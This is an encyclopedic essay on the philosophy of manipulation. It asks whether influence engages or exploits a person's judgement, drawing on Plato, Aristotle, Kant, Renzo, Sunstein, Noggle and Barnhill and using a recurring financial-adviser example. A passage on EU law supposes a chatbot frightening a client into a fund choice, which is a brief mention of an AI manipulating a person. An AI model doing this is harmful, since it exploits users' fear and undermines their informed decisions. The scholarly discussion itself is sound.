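# Persuasion and Manipulation: Does an Influence Improve or Exploit a Person's Capacity to Judge?

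## What the criterion says and where it comes from

In ethics, manipulation is a way of changing what people believe, feel or do that relies on neither threats nor honest argument, and that most people find objectionable. Philosophers came to the subject late, and discuss it mainly where consent matters: in medicine, advertising, politics and, more recently, online services. In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware called it one of the least studied concepts related to power, and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, thought this was still true after four decades of further work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, sorts the existing definitions into several families and finds difficulties in all the main ones. One old and persistent idea is that good influence helps people judge, while manipulation exploits the ways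 they judge badly.

### Influence and its kinds

Influence here means an attempt by one person (the influencer) to change the belief, feeling or choice of another (the receiver). Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives two clear cases of influence that is not manipulation. In the first, a robber makes Valerie choose between her money and her life. This is coercion, which is influence by threats that leave the receiver no acceptable alternative. In the second, a charity worker tries to get Valerie's money by pointing out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. This is rational persuasion, which is influence by offering reasons and evidence that the receiver can assess.

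As a working definition, manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually think objectionable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's running example, Irving has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan and is unwilling to force her. He can still exaggerate the plan's drawbacks, make her feel guilty about it, nag, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. What else defines manipulation is disputed.

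The clause about objection is necessary because without it, everything short of argument or threat counts as manipulation, including Todd's example of a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes his date will feel attracted to him, not that she will reflect on his choice of cologne. Few would say he is manipulating her. Todd suspects this is because the man exploits no special knowledge of her psychology, or because people who agree to go on a date know that such tactics are part of it. Still, the clause only records a reaction that a theory of manipulation has to explain.

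The word "manipulation" also covers influence that has little to do with judgement. Noggle takes from the philosopher Joel Rudinow the case of Smith, who asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night. The admitting officer refuses. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make a scene, does so, and comes back with policemen who recommend that the clinic keep him for observation. He gets the policemen to believe that he is a suicide risk, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation. He also leaves the officer with no workable choice but to admit him, though the officer's reasoning is sound throughout. Noggle calls this situational manipulation, and puts gerrymandering, which need not change anybody's mind, in the same class. A criterion based on judgement is therefore of little use in situational cases, and properly applies to psychological manipulation.

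### The criterion, and an adviser with a fund to sell

Under the judgement criterion, influence is legitimate when it engages or improves the receiver's capacity to judge, and manipulative when it exploits that capacity's limits. The capacity to judge is the ability, in a given situation, to notice relevant considerations, weigh them and reject bad ones. It varies from hour to hour. A surgeon at the end of a night shift knows what she knew at the start but may weigh it worse. The limits include scarce attention, fatigue, fear, deference to status and lack of information. Massimo Renzo and Cass Sunstein, among others, have developed more exact modern versions of the idea.

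Suppose a financial adviser wants a client to move 100,000 from a fund that charges 0.5% a year to one that charges 2%. The annual charge goes from 500 to 2,000, so the move costs him an extra 1,500 in the first year, leaving aside any difference in what the funds earn. She has several ways to go about it:

- She can show him both fees and how to check them, and then argue that the dearer fund is worth the money.
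- She can describe the dearer fund accurately and leave the fee out. This relies on an information asymmetry, a situation in which the influencer knows relevant facts that the receiver does not.
- She can dwell on a market crash until he is frightened.
- She can press the point in the third hour of the meeting, when he would agree to a good deal in order to go home.
- She can lean on her title.

The first two cases are easy to judge by this criterion. A client who knows both fees and can check them is able to weigh the proposal, while a client who never hears of the fee is not. The informed client may well accept, since nothing in the example makes the more expensive fund a bad choice. The other cases depend on details. Markets do crash, so a client who has never thought about that has missed something relevant, and a title may be fair evidence that its holder understands funds. We would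 need to know whether the fear or the deference helped the client compare the fee with what he gets for it or stopped him from doing so. The third-hour case looks worse, because the length of the meeting has no bearing on the merits of either fund.

The criterion also doesn't put every influence in exactly one category. Wearing cologne doesn't engage anyone's judgement or obviously exploit a limit of it, so it fits neither half. A single conversation can fit both, as when the adviser presents sound figures about crashes but waits until the third hour, when the listener is likely to be tired.

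### Which influences are manipulative, and what is wrong with them

The criterion as worded conflates two questions: which influences are manipulative, and what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the identification question and the evaluation question, and shows how answers that look harmless separately can together imply something implausible. If manipulation is every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and manipulation is always wrong, then all such influences are wrong, including dressing up for a job interview.

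Allen Wood thinks moral argument goes better when a word like "manipulation" refers to objective facts about a situation, which can then serve as reasons for condemning it. He therefore objects to settling both questions by defining manipulation as wrongful, the way murder is defined as wrongful homicide. According to the same entry, most philosophers agree with him.

Keeping the questions apart allows for justified manipulation. Suppose Tonya, a terrorist, has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, her interrogator, manipulates her into revealing where it is. This is still manipulation, but it seems justified. If manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, it always counts against an act but can be outweighed, so Irving ought to prefer an equally effective honest method if he has one. If it is wrong only *prima facie*, there is a presumption against it that some circumstances remove entirely. If they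 do so here, he has no moral reason to prefer the honest method. Marcia Baron defends a combination of the two views. She holds that the presumption sometimes lapses altogether, as it plausibly does for misdirection in a game, and that the wrong can still be outweighed when the presumption stands.

Manipulation can seem wrong even when it benefits the person manipulated, so harm may not fully explain the wrong. Harm is the obvious explanation in the adviser's case, because her client loses money. But if he already held the expensive fund, and she frightened him into the cheap one with a crash story she knew was exaggerated, he would be 1,500 better off after a year and would still seem to have a complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about nudges, which are deliberate changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options or greatly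 changing costs. Showing that a nudge benefits people does not settle whether it wrongfully manipulates them.

The other familiar candidate is autonomy, a person's control over her own choices, but it also faces a difficult case. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner. When she wavers, Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to have supported her autonomy, but it would have been better to find another way. A defender of the autonomy account can answer that Irving undermined her autonomy temporarily but supported it overall.

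The judgement criterion suggests a related answer, that manipulation is wrong because it exploits weak points in someone's judgement, whether the result is good or bad for him. But this is a further moral claim. One can accept the criterion as a way of sorting influences and still reject it as an account of why some of them are wrong.

### Manipulation in the free will debate

Philosophers who write about free will also use the word "manipulation" for something far more drastic. In Todd's version, neuroscientists secretly put a chip in Jones's brain and use it to give him a desire to rob a store. Harry Frankfurt had proposed, roughly, that people act freely when they act on desires they want to have, so the neuroscientists also make Jones want to have the desire to rob it. He now meets Frankfurt's condition and still does not seem free. Some philosophers go on to argue that a person in a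 deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything anyone does, is no freer than Jones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls what happens to Jones global manipulation, the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, usually by extraordinary means. Ordinary manipulation leaves the receiver's capacity to judge in place and works through it. The adviser's client can still ask about the fee or sleep on the decision, while Jones can do nothing comparable about the chip, so intuitions about Jones are a poor guide to the client's case. Few people have explored whether ordinary manipulation also takes away a little freedom.

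### Flattery, the bent ruler and the machinery of persuasion

The idea behind the criterion is much older than the philosophical literature on manipulation. It began as a complaint about rhetoric, the practice of public speaking. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates tells a famous teacher of rhetoric that it is a branch of flattery, and a knack rather than an art. He says that flattery "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best", and that the flatterer cannot explain the things he deals in. Cookery is passed off as medicine in this way, and rhetoric stands to justice as cookery does to medicine.

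So far this complaint is about what the speaker aims at and fails to understand. Plato's Socrates then brings in the listener's judgement in an aside. If the soul did not oversee the body, he says, and the body itself had to judge between cook and doctor by the gratification each gave it, nobody could tell healthy food from tasty food. The cook succeeds when the body judges instead of the soul. Plato did not reject persuasive speech altogether. Leeten (2019) notes in *Kant and the Problem of “True Eloquence”* that the same dialogue also contains the ambition of a "true rhetoric".

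In the opening chapter of *Rhetoric*, Aristotle treats the damage as something done to the listener. He complains that earlier handbooks deal mostly with stirring up prejudice, pity and anger, which have nothing to do with the facts of a case. Aristotle says it is wrong to move those who judge a lawsuit to anger, envy or pity: "one might as well warp a carpenter's rule before using it." A carpenter with a warped rule gets every later measurement wrong and cannot discover the fault by measuring again with the same rule. Contaminated consent raises much the same difficulty, because the agreement offered in defence of an influence was produced by that influence.

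Aristotle also noticed that the same kind of speech is more dangerous before some audiences than others. Members of a political assembly decide about their own vital interests and are well able to guard against irrelevant talk, but jurors decide other people's affairs, listen for their own satisfaction, and "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them". He therefore approved of courts, such as the Areopagus in Athens, that forbade speakers to stray from the point.

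Yet in the next chapter Aristotle lists emotion as one of the three means of persuasion that belong to the art, along with the speaker's character and the proof. People judge differently when they are pleased and friendly than when they are pained and hostile, so a speaker has to know what the emotions are and what arouses them. He defends the art as a whole on several grounds. Truth and justice naturally tend to prevail, and when they don't, the fault lies with those who spoke for them. Some audiences cannot follow instruction, even from a speaker with exact knowledge. And a person who can argue both sides sees the facts more clearly and can answer someone who argues unfairly.

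It is not obvious how this fits with the bent ruler. He may object only to feelings that have no connection to the case, and to handbooks that teach only how to arouse them, which would leave room for anger at something that deserves it. He is stricter about character than one might expect, since he holds that trust should come from what the speaker says and not from what people thought of him before he began. By that standard, an adviser should earn trust by laying out both fees rather than by relying on her title.

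Kant was harsher. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he describes the art of persuasion as winning people over "before they have weighed the matter", so that their verdict is not free. He thought it unfit for the courtroom and the pulpit. In a footnote, he adds that it moves people "like machines" to a judgement that loses all its weight with them once they reflect calmly. He also says that playing on people's weaknesses for one's own purpose deserves no respect, however good the purpose. This answers both of the modern questions. The sign of such persuasion is a judgement that would not survive reflection, and the persuasion is wrong even when the outcome is good. Kant would give the adviser who frightened her client into the cheaper fund no credit for the 1,500.

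Kant did not condemn all fine speaking. In the same footnote he admires the speaker who sees the issue clearly, commands the language and cares about what is truly good. Scholars disagree about how much room this leaves for rhetoric. Scott Stroud thinks Kant's work provides the basis for a non-manipulative rhetoric. Leeten thinks this reading is too generous. He argues that Kant's target was the rhetoric taught in eighteenth-century German schools, which had its own doctrine of "true eloquence", and that Kant despised any technique of speech, even in a good cause. If Leeten is right, Kant's standard is much stricter than the judgement criterion, which allows a speaker to use practised technique as long as it helps the audience weigh the matter.

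In *Saving Persuasion* (2006), the political theorist Bryan Garsten defends rhetoric against a modern suspicion that he traces to early modern political thought, drawing on an older, classical tradition of rhetoric and judgement. He argues that the parts of rhetoric that seem most dangerous, the appeals to emotion, to religious values and to the commitments of particular communities, can draw out citizens' capacity for good judgement. Some theorists want public deliberation to be dispassionate and to aim at consensus, but Garsten thinks partisan and passionate speech can make citizens deliberate more. His view is compatible with the judgement criterion, since he too measures speech by what it does for judgement, but he rejects the assumption that feeling and loyalty limit judgement. He claims only that these appeals can help, however, and an appeal to fear that leads one client to ask his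 first serious question about risk may stop another from asking about the fee.

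## The view that legitimate influence engages a person's judgement

Tactics that people call manipulative, such as guilt trips, flattery and well-timed silence about a fee, work in quite different ways, and most have an acceptable counterpart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows, for example, that making someone feel guilty about a plan may be proper if the plan is seriously immoral. The judgement criterion can explain both the variety of tactics and their acceptable counterparts. It holds that the technique matters less than how it affects a person's ability to see and weigh whatever bears on his choice. Guilt can help him judge a plan by drawing his attention to something wrong with it, but if nothing is wrong, he is weighing a false consideration.

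The criterion also explains why people resent manipulation when nobody has threatened them. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, observed that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves them intact but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The client whose adviser has frightened him can still keep his old fund, but he has lost a decent chance to decide whether he wants to. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2015), describes the complaint similarly. The chooser often feels betrayed when he finds out that someone else has denied him a fair chance to make up his own mind.

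### From bypassing reason to exploiting it

Philosophers often say that manipulation bypasses reason, but as a definition this is too narrow. It fits subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, where a hidden message makes viewers want a Coke without their weighing any reasons. It also fits what Eric Cave calls motive manipulation, which works on motives that the receiver is not conscious of, though Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation is like this. But subliminal messages are probably much less powerful than people think, and none of the tactics open to Irving in the encyclopedia's example completely bypasses Tonya's reasoning. When he exaggerates the drawbacks of her plan, he relies on her to reason, because the exaggeration can change her mind only if she takes it into account.

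Raz's remark suggests a looser view, that manipulation brings non-rational influences into a person's deliberation. This covers too much. A graphic picture of a smoker's lung may tell a smoker nothing he didn't know. Appeals to the Golden Rule work partly by getting people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, and a good suit at an interview is poor evidence of what the applicant is usually like. Few people would call all of these manipulative. Feelings may well be part of reason too, as one could reply, but then we need to know which appeals to feeling are manipulative, which is close to the question we started with.

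Jason Hanna looks instead at what happens to the deliberation. For him manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". The picture of the lung is then acceptable if it helps the smoker give cancer its due weight. (Moti Gorin, whose own account is related, denies that the receiver's reasoning has to suffer at all.)

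Massimo Renzo gives the most detailed version of this view. He points out that getting someone to act against her reasons isn't enough for manipulation, because one could do that by drugging her or hitting her on the head. A manipulator needs her faculties in working order. Tom Sawyer, for example, feigns enthusiasm for painting Aunt Polly's fence to get his friends to decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting it. In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021), Renzo distinguishes two results a manipulator may want. The receiver may fail to do what she has reason to do, as when he plays on a colleague's insecurity to turn her against an anti-discrimination policy. Or she may do the right thing for the wrong reason, as when he gets her to back the policy only because it will impress her boss. In a 2025 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo describes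 the receiver's capacity to respond to reasons as "not extinguished, but exploited". The manipulator uses that capacity to defeat her own efforts to do what she has reason to do.

Renzo uses the word "exploited" because manipulation need not impair a person's reasoning. In his main example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb among innocent people. Bianca reasonably concludes that she must kill Clint. In a variant, odd lighting in the building produces the same false evidence by accident. In another, Al passes it on because he sincerely and reasonably believes it. Bianca reasons equally well in all three cases, and she can't tell the lying Al from the honest one. If manipulation had to damage her reasoning, she would not be a victim of it in any of them. Renzo grants that she is as autonomous, and as responsible for what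 she does, when Al lies as when the lighting misleads her. But only the lying Al intends her good reasoning to lead her to a conclusion that the facts don't support. Renzo argues that this shifts some or all of the liability to defensive harm from Bianca to Al. Being liable to defensive harm here means, roughly, having lost the right not to be harmed by people protecting Clint.

The example shows that the judgement criterion needs a slight clarification to refer to a person's capacity to judge in the situation at hand. That capacity includes the ability to reject bad considerations, which Al has taken from Bianca here even though he has left her general capacity to judge intact.

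### How much engagement is enough?

Sunstein's definition is more practical, partly because he has regulators in mind. He counts an attempt to influence someone's choice as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. A sign warning of deer on a remote road is clearly not manipulative, while subliminal advertising clearly is. His intermediate cases include a vivid presentation of the advantages of a particular mortgage and a website redesigned to draw customers towards the most expensive products. The phrase "to the extent that" makes manipulation a matter of degree, so an advertisement that uses nostalgia to sell a slide projector can be manipulative but fairly harmless.

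Sunstein leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose, because how much deliberation a choice deserves depends on the choice. Many good choices involve hardly any, and a person who picks a sandwich without reflecting has not been wronged. Sunstein admits that such cases also pose a problem for his account. Attraction to a food or a person is properly automatic, so a friend who changes it with a well-chosen picture and no argument has not failed to engage deliberation that should have taken place. Some people would still call what she did manipulative. Sunstein credits this problem to the philosopher Anne Barnhill and leaves it open.

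Ten years later, Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, describes manipulation slightly differently, as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The change from "engage" to "respect" helps with the case of a man who wears cologne on a date, since he doesn't engage his date's reflection but hardly disrespects it. But whether an influence engaged someone's deliberation is at least partly a psychological question, whereas "respect" is a moral word, so two people who agree on all the psychology can still disagree about whether an influence was respectful. Sunstein, like Allen Wood, wants to define manipulation before judging it, but he also says that his preferred definitions contain something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong. That account presumably lies in the word "respect".

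### Three strengths of the criterion

These authors differ in what they require of an influencer. One can require that influence engage the receiver's judgement, not make it worse, or make it better. The example of the adviser who wants to move her client from the fund charging 0.5% to the one charging 2% shows how much these requirements differ.

| What the adviser does | Must engage judgement | Must not worsen it | Must improve it |
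|---|---|---|---|
| Shows both fees and argues her case | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Leaves the fee out | Passes | Depends on the comparison | Fails |
| Dwells on a market crash | Passes if he thinks, fails if he panics | Passes if he had overlooked the risk, fails if fear drives out the fee | Passes only if he ends up weighing risk better |
| Presses the point in the third hour | Fails | Depends on why the meeting ran long | Fails |
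| Leans on her title | Passes only if he considers what the title is worth | Passes if he gives the title no more weight than it deserves | Usually fails |

The adviser can leave out the fee and still engage the client's judgement. The client may think hard about everything the adviser tells him and never learn the one fact that would have changed his mind. Bianca thought hard too. Sunstein could answer that judgement working on such partial material is not *sufficiently* engaged, but then his view depends mostly on what "sufficiently" means.

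The same silence is a problem for the requirement not to worsen judgement, because "worse" needs a comparison. The client still doesn't know the fee after the meeting, just as he didn't before it, and if anything he knows more about the fund. He is worse off only compared with a client who heard an honest description. A defender of the requirement can instead say that the adviser's description seemed complete and so stopped the client from asking about the fee. This reply seems safer, because it doesn't oblige everyone who influences someone to disclose everything.

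If the adviser deliberately prolonged the meeting into its third hour, she made his judgement worse. If the meeting ran long by accident and she waited, fatigue made his judgement worse and she took advantage of it. In the second case she meets the requirement not to worsen anything, read literally. That seems wrong, and it is a further reason to include "exploit" in the criterion.

Requiring an influence to improve the receiver's judgement rules out every bad case in the table, but it also rules out harmless ones. Suppose the client already knows and understands both fees. An adviser who repeats them accurately has not improved his judgement, but nobody would say that she has manipulated him. Improvement is a good thing to hope for from a teacher, a doctor or a public information campaign, but it is too strict as a test for manipulation. The most defensible form of the view is therefore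 the middle one with a ban on exploitation added, so that an influencer must neither damage the receiver's capacity to judge nor take advantage of its limits.

### Nudges and boosts

In practice, the strictest version would ask people to do something close to what the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff call boosting. A nudge steers one choice, while a boost teaches or strengthens a skill of judgement. If the adviser's firm wanted its clients to choose cheap funds, it could nudge them by putting the cheapest at the top of the list, or boost them by showing them how to turn a percentage charge into money over time. Ignoring returns, a 2% annual charge takes about 18,300 out of 100,000 over ten years, and a 0.5% charge takes about 4,900. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling the two apart by what remains once the intervention stops. If the firm reordered the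 list, the nudged clients would probably go back to choosing as they did before, but a client who had learned the calculation could use it at another firm, on a fund the first adviser had never heard of. A boost also needs the client's cooperation, so it's hard to give him one without his knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the survival figure for its effect is a standard example of nudging. If she instead taught patients to convert either figure into the other, she would be boosting. Defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to present the odds somehow, and that even if she gives both figures, she must give one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies by comparing this to a crowded subway car. Jones can't avoid bumping into people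 there, but it doesn't follow that he may deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, the fact that some framing is unavoidable does not by itself justify choosing a frame to steer someone.

Some nudges, however, pass the weaker versions. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that a person can reason well while being nudged, because many of the rules of thumb that nudges rely on are good and she can drop them when she sees a better way to reason. For example, taking the first fund on a list is sensible if the people who wrote the list are competent. But Parmer also concludes that if nudged people reason well, a designer can rely on them to guide themselves towards the designer's own ends. This is very like Renzo's point about Tom Sawyer.

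Others think nudging is worse than it looks, even when it is kindly meant. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch compare a driver who wears her seat belt because the law makes her with an imaginary person who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has at least chosen, though from a limited set of options. Hausman and Welch find it "alarmingly intrusive" to shape people's choices for their own benefit, to the extent that doing so lessens people's control over their own evaluations. Listing a fund first lessens a client's control very little if he can see the fees, and rather more if the list is all he has to go on.

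The strictest version would require us to replace every nudge with a boost, but a patient due in surgery in an hour has no time for a lesson in probability. The surgeon probably satisfies the middle version if she gives him both figures in plain words.

### Why it would be wrong to exploit someone's judgement

Those who hold this criterion usually explain why manipulation is wrong in one of two ways. Kant's followers start from his prohibition on using other people merely as means. Claudia Mills applies this to manipulation, saying that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the receiver.

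Christine Korsgaard argues that a deceived person cannot freely choose to contribute to an action's real end, because she doesn't know what it is. If the client knows both fees and knows that the adviser earns her living by selling funds, he can still decide to buy from her. If he thinks they are simply looking for the best place for his savings, he can't make that decision. Renzo finds it less helpful to say that a manipulated person isn't acting on her own reasons, since everybody responds to the world as it appears to them and would sometimes act differently with better evidence. He thinks the problem is that the manipulator makes the other person's reasoning part of the plan. For Kant, the power to reason and set ends gives people their special standing, and the manipulator puts that same power to use.

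The Kantian explanation faces two worries. The first is that Kant seems to have had a very intellectual picture of rational agency, and someone who adopted all of it might conclude that only unemotional argument shows respect. Renzo's version avoids this conclusion because it allows that appeals to feeling can help people respond to their reasons. The second is that the prohibition on using people merely as means is hard to define. Kleingeld (2024) notes in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* that it is one of Kant's most famous ideas but has proved hard to spell out precisely. Her own reading makes it depend on actual consent, which is a problem when applying it to manipulation because manipulators are often good at obtaining consent.

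The welfare explanation is that people usually know more than outsiders do about their own tastes, plans and circumstances. The client knows whether he may need his money next year and how badly he sleeps when markets fall, while the adviser mostly has to guess. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) associates this idea with Mill and Hayek, and he groups manipulation with lies and paternalistic coercion because all three displace the choices of the people whose lives are affected. He adds, in discussing paternalistic coercion, that people who choose badly can learn from their errors.

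This argument is consistent with a criterion that starts from the ways in which people judge badly, because it depends only on the comparative claim that the receiver's judgement, working normally, is a better guide to his interests than someone else's plan for him. But it doesn't provide an objection to every case of manipulation. Sunstein treats the norm against manipulation as a heuristic, a rule that generally works well but sometimes leads to serious errors, particularly where the manipulator is well informed and means well. He gives the example of a smoker who desperately wants to quit. Another example is the client whom the adviser scares into the cheaper fund, since he saves 1,500 a year. On welfare grounds, the client can complain only that advisers who behave like this will, on the whole, do harm. A Kantian can say that the adviser wronged *him*, which is closer to how the client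 is likely to feel.

### Whose reasons, and autonomy over how long?

Hanna and Renzo both need a standard for good deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "reason" can refer to objective, subjective, procedural, moral or prudential reasons, among others, and it is doubtful that anyone can assess the approach until its defenders choose among them. The choice affects which cases count as good deliberation. Bianca's reasoning was procedurally sound, but she got the facts wrong. The colleague who backs the anti-discrimination policy to impress her boss is responding to a good prudential reason, so she has made a mistake only if she should have responded to moral reasons.

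Renzo's 2021 paper suggests an answer. He sets aside cases in which the manipulator changes the circumstances, as by placing human shields in front of soldiers, or implants new values, as in the brainwashing of child soldiers. In the remaining cases, the manipulator leaves the receiver's goals and values unchanged and confuses her about what they require. The reasons that count are then the ones she really has, given her goals and values and the true facts. By this standard, Bianca has no reason to kill Clint, since she wants to protect innocent people and he is innocent. The answer also works well for the adviser's client, who wants to retire comfortably and is mistaken about which fund will help.

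Judging an influence by the receiver's own values works less well when those values are bad. Suppose Irving plays on Tonya's vanity to get her to help a neighbour, and she cares nothing for neighbours. If only her own values count, he may not have led her away from any reason. If moral reasons count whether she cares or not, she has done the right thing for the wrong reason, and he has manipulated her. Still, there is a case for staying close to the receiver's own goals, because critics who supply the reasons themselves can easily find manipulation behind every choice they dislike. Sarah Skwire, fairly or not, accuses the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of suspecting manipulation wherever consumers choose differently than the two economists would, and she sees in this a contempt for poorer people's decisions.

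Another objection is that manipulation sometimes leaves people more autonomous. In the best-known case, Irving manipulates Tonya to stop her returning to an abusive partner. In a milder case, a teacher tricks a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own views. Over ten years, the trick improves her capacity to judge, so it would seem to be legitimate even by the strictest version of the criterion.

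A defender can avoid that result by specifying that the relevant capacity to judge is the one used in the decision at hand. The teacher interfered with that capacity while the student was deciding about the class. What happened later bears on whether the teacher was justified, and he may well have been. The same reply is available for Irving, though it won't satisfy people who think it wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to give her more of it later. One can also deny that Irving did anything wrong, but then it's hard to see why an honest way of helping would have been better.

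Renzo replies that when I manipulate you into reaching a goal of yours, I make your happiness my end, but I don't treat you as someone free to decide whether and how to pursue your own ends. I am still imposing an end on you, even though you happen to get what you want. This argument doesn't depend on adding up amounts of autonomy. It seems right about the teacher, but less clearly right about Tonya, who had already made the decision that Irving was helping her to keep. Sarah Buss rejects the connection with autonomy altogether, because the manipulated person still makes her own choice.

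### A similar test in European law

European Union law contains tests close to the middle version of the criterion, none of which requires a trader or a platform to improve anyone's judgement. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice distorts consumers' behaviour when it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and so leads them into a transaction they would not otherwise have made. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not apply to practices already covered by the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection regulation. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive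 techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only where the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so a chatbot that scared the client into the cheaper fund would probably escape it.

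## The view that manipulation plants mistakes or hides itself

We would have to know a good deal about what was going on in a frightened client's mind to apply the judgement criterion to him. Two rival views define manipulation by features that are easier to find. On the first view, a manipulator tries to put a particular mistake into someone's mind, and on the second, he hides what he is doing.

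### Levers and their proper settings

Robert Noggle gave an influential early version of the mistake view in a 1996 paper, which Barnhill quotes at length in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. Noggle compares the manipulator to someone adjusting the levers of a machine. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has a proper setting. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to all the relevant ones and no others. Her desires should follow what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should draw her attention to what matters most in the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move one of these levers away from the setting he himself thinks is right for her.

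Iago fits this description. He gives Othello false beliefs about his wife, unwarranted suspicions, and a jealousy that ends in her death. The financial adviser fits it too. When she dwells on a market crash, she wants her client to be more afraid than the risk warrants. When she leaves the 2% fee out of her description, he may not form a false belief, but she knows he is failing to consider something relevant.

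The account allows for appeals to emotion. Noggle imagines someone describing starving children in Rwanda so vividly that the listener becomes sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. He calls this "non-rational counselling" because it moves a lever towards its proper setting. He says the same of a psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that match what the patient already believes he has reason to do.

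The psychologist's case shows how this view differs from the judgement criterion. The patient's judgement plays no part in the conditioning, so only the result counts in its favour. That seems acceptable if he asked for the treatment. If the psychologist did it secretly, the 1996 definition would still not count it as manipulation, because the resulting desires are the right ones. But the patient would have good reason to object that nobody gave him a chance to weigh the change, and the judgement criterion explains that objection better.

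Claudia Mills proposed a narrower version of the mistake view, in which the manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill objects that some manipulators offer no reasons. For example, a person selling a house might bake cookies before a viewing because the smell makes visitors more inclined to make an offer. Noggle's account covers this case, since the smell at the viewing is a poor basis for buying a house. It also explains why a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window is not manipulating anyone, since the smell is a good basis for wanting a cookie.

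This pair of cases is good evidence for the mistake view, because the technique is the same in both and the only difference is how well the response fits its object. The judgement criterion leads to the same verdicts, but it relies on the mistake view's explanation of them. The smell interferes with the buyer's judgement only because smells have so little to do with the merits of houses.

Guilt works in the same way. In another of Barnhill's examples, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil and her father, Mike, thinks she should save the money. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels. If he had made her feel just as guilty about embezzling from her employer, he would not have manipulated her.

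### Self-interest and weakness

Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad. If Mike secretly gave Janice ecstasy to make her more agreeable, her emotions and deliberation would be far from ideal, but drugging someone doesn't seem to be manipulation. Barnhill therefore requires the influence to act directly on beliefs, desires or emotions, though she admits that "directly" is imprecise. She also excludes plain lying, which Noggle counts as manipulation, and intimidation, as when a stranger at a clearance sale glares at you until you let go of a ten-dollar coat. She concedes that these exclusions look ad hoc.

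Barnhill's most interesting addition is that the manipulator produces a fault of a kind that is *typically* not in the receiver's self-interest, or is unlikely to be in the circumstances. In one of her invented cases, a political adviser tells a president that tough-looking decisions, including an invasion, will help to get him re-elected, and the president goes ahead for that reason. The adviser knows that invading a country to keep one's job falls far short of the ideal, but Barnhill sees this as advice, not manipulation. She qualifies the condition because manipulation can benefit the receiver, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn heart patient until he takes his medicine.

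If greed typically serves the greedy person's interests, the solution implies that an adviser who stirs up a client's greed well beyond what she thinks reasonable manipulates him only if the greed is likely to harm him. Oddly, whether she has manipulated him would then depend partly on the fund's prospects. The president's case also has a simpler explanation. His adviser sincerely gave him relevant information and left him to weigh it. He weighed it badly, but the adviser did not affect his ability to weigh it well.

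Barnhill also offers a plainer version of her account, in which a manipulator makes someone give in to a weakness, sometimes after creating it. For example, a member of Congress gives a speech full of acronyms and obscure government programmes, then holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down and says the economy will tank if the bill passes. Wanting to make sense of information quickly is normally a strength, but the speech turns it into a weakness. This version is very close to a rule against exploiting the limits of someone's judgement. To identify manipulation, we apparently need to know how someone came to be in a faulty state, as well as which states are faulty.

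### Nagging, and manipulation as pressure

A teenager who nags his mother for a new phone doesn't trick her. She knows what he wants and has no false beliefs about phones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for this view with peer pressure, charm offensives and emotional blackmail, none of which obviously works by planting a faulty belief or feeling.

Some philosophers treat these tactics as pressure that falls short of coercion. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but he takes it to keep on good terms with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Persuasion puts no pressure on the patient and coercion puts a great deal, so the doctor's behaviour falls between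 the two.

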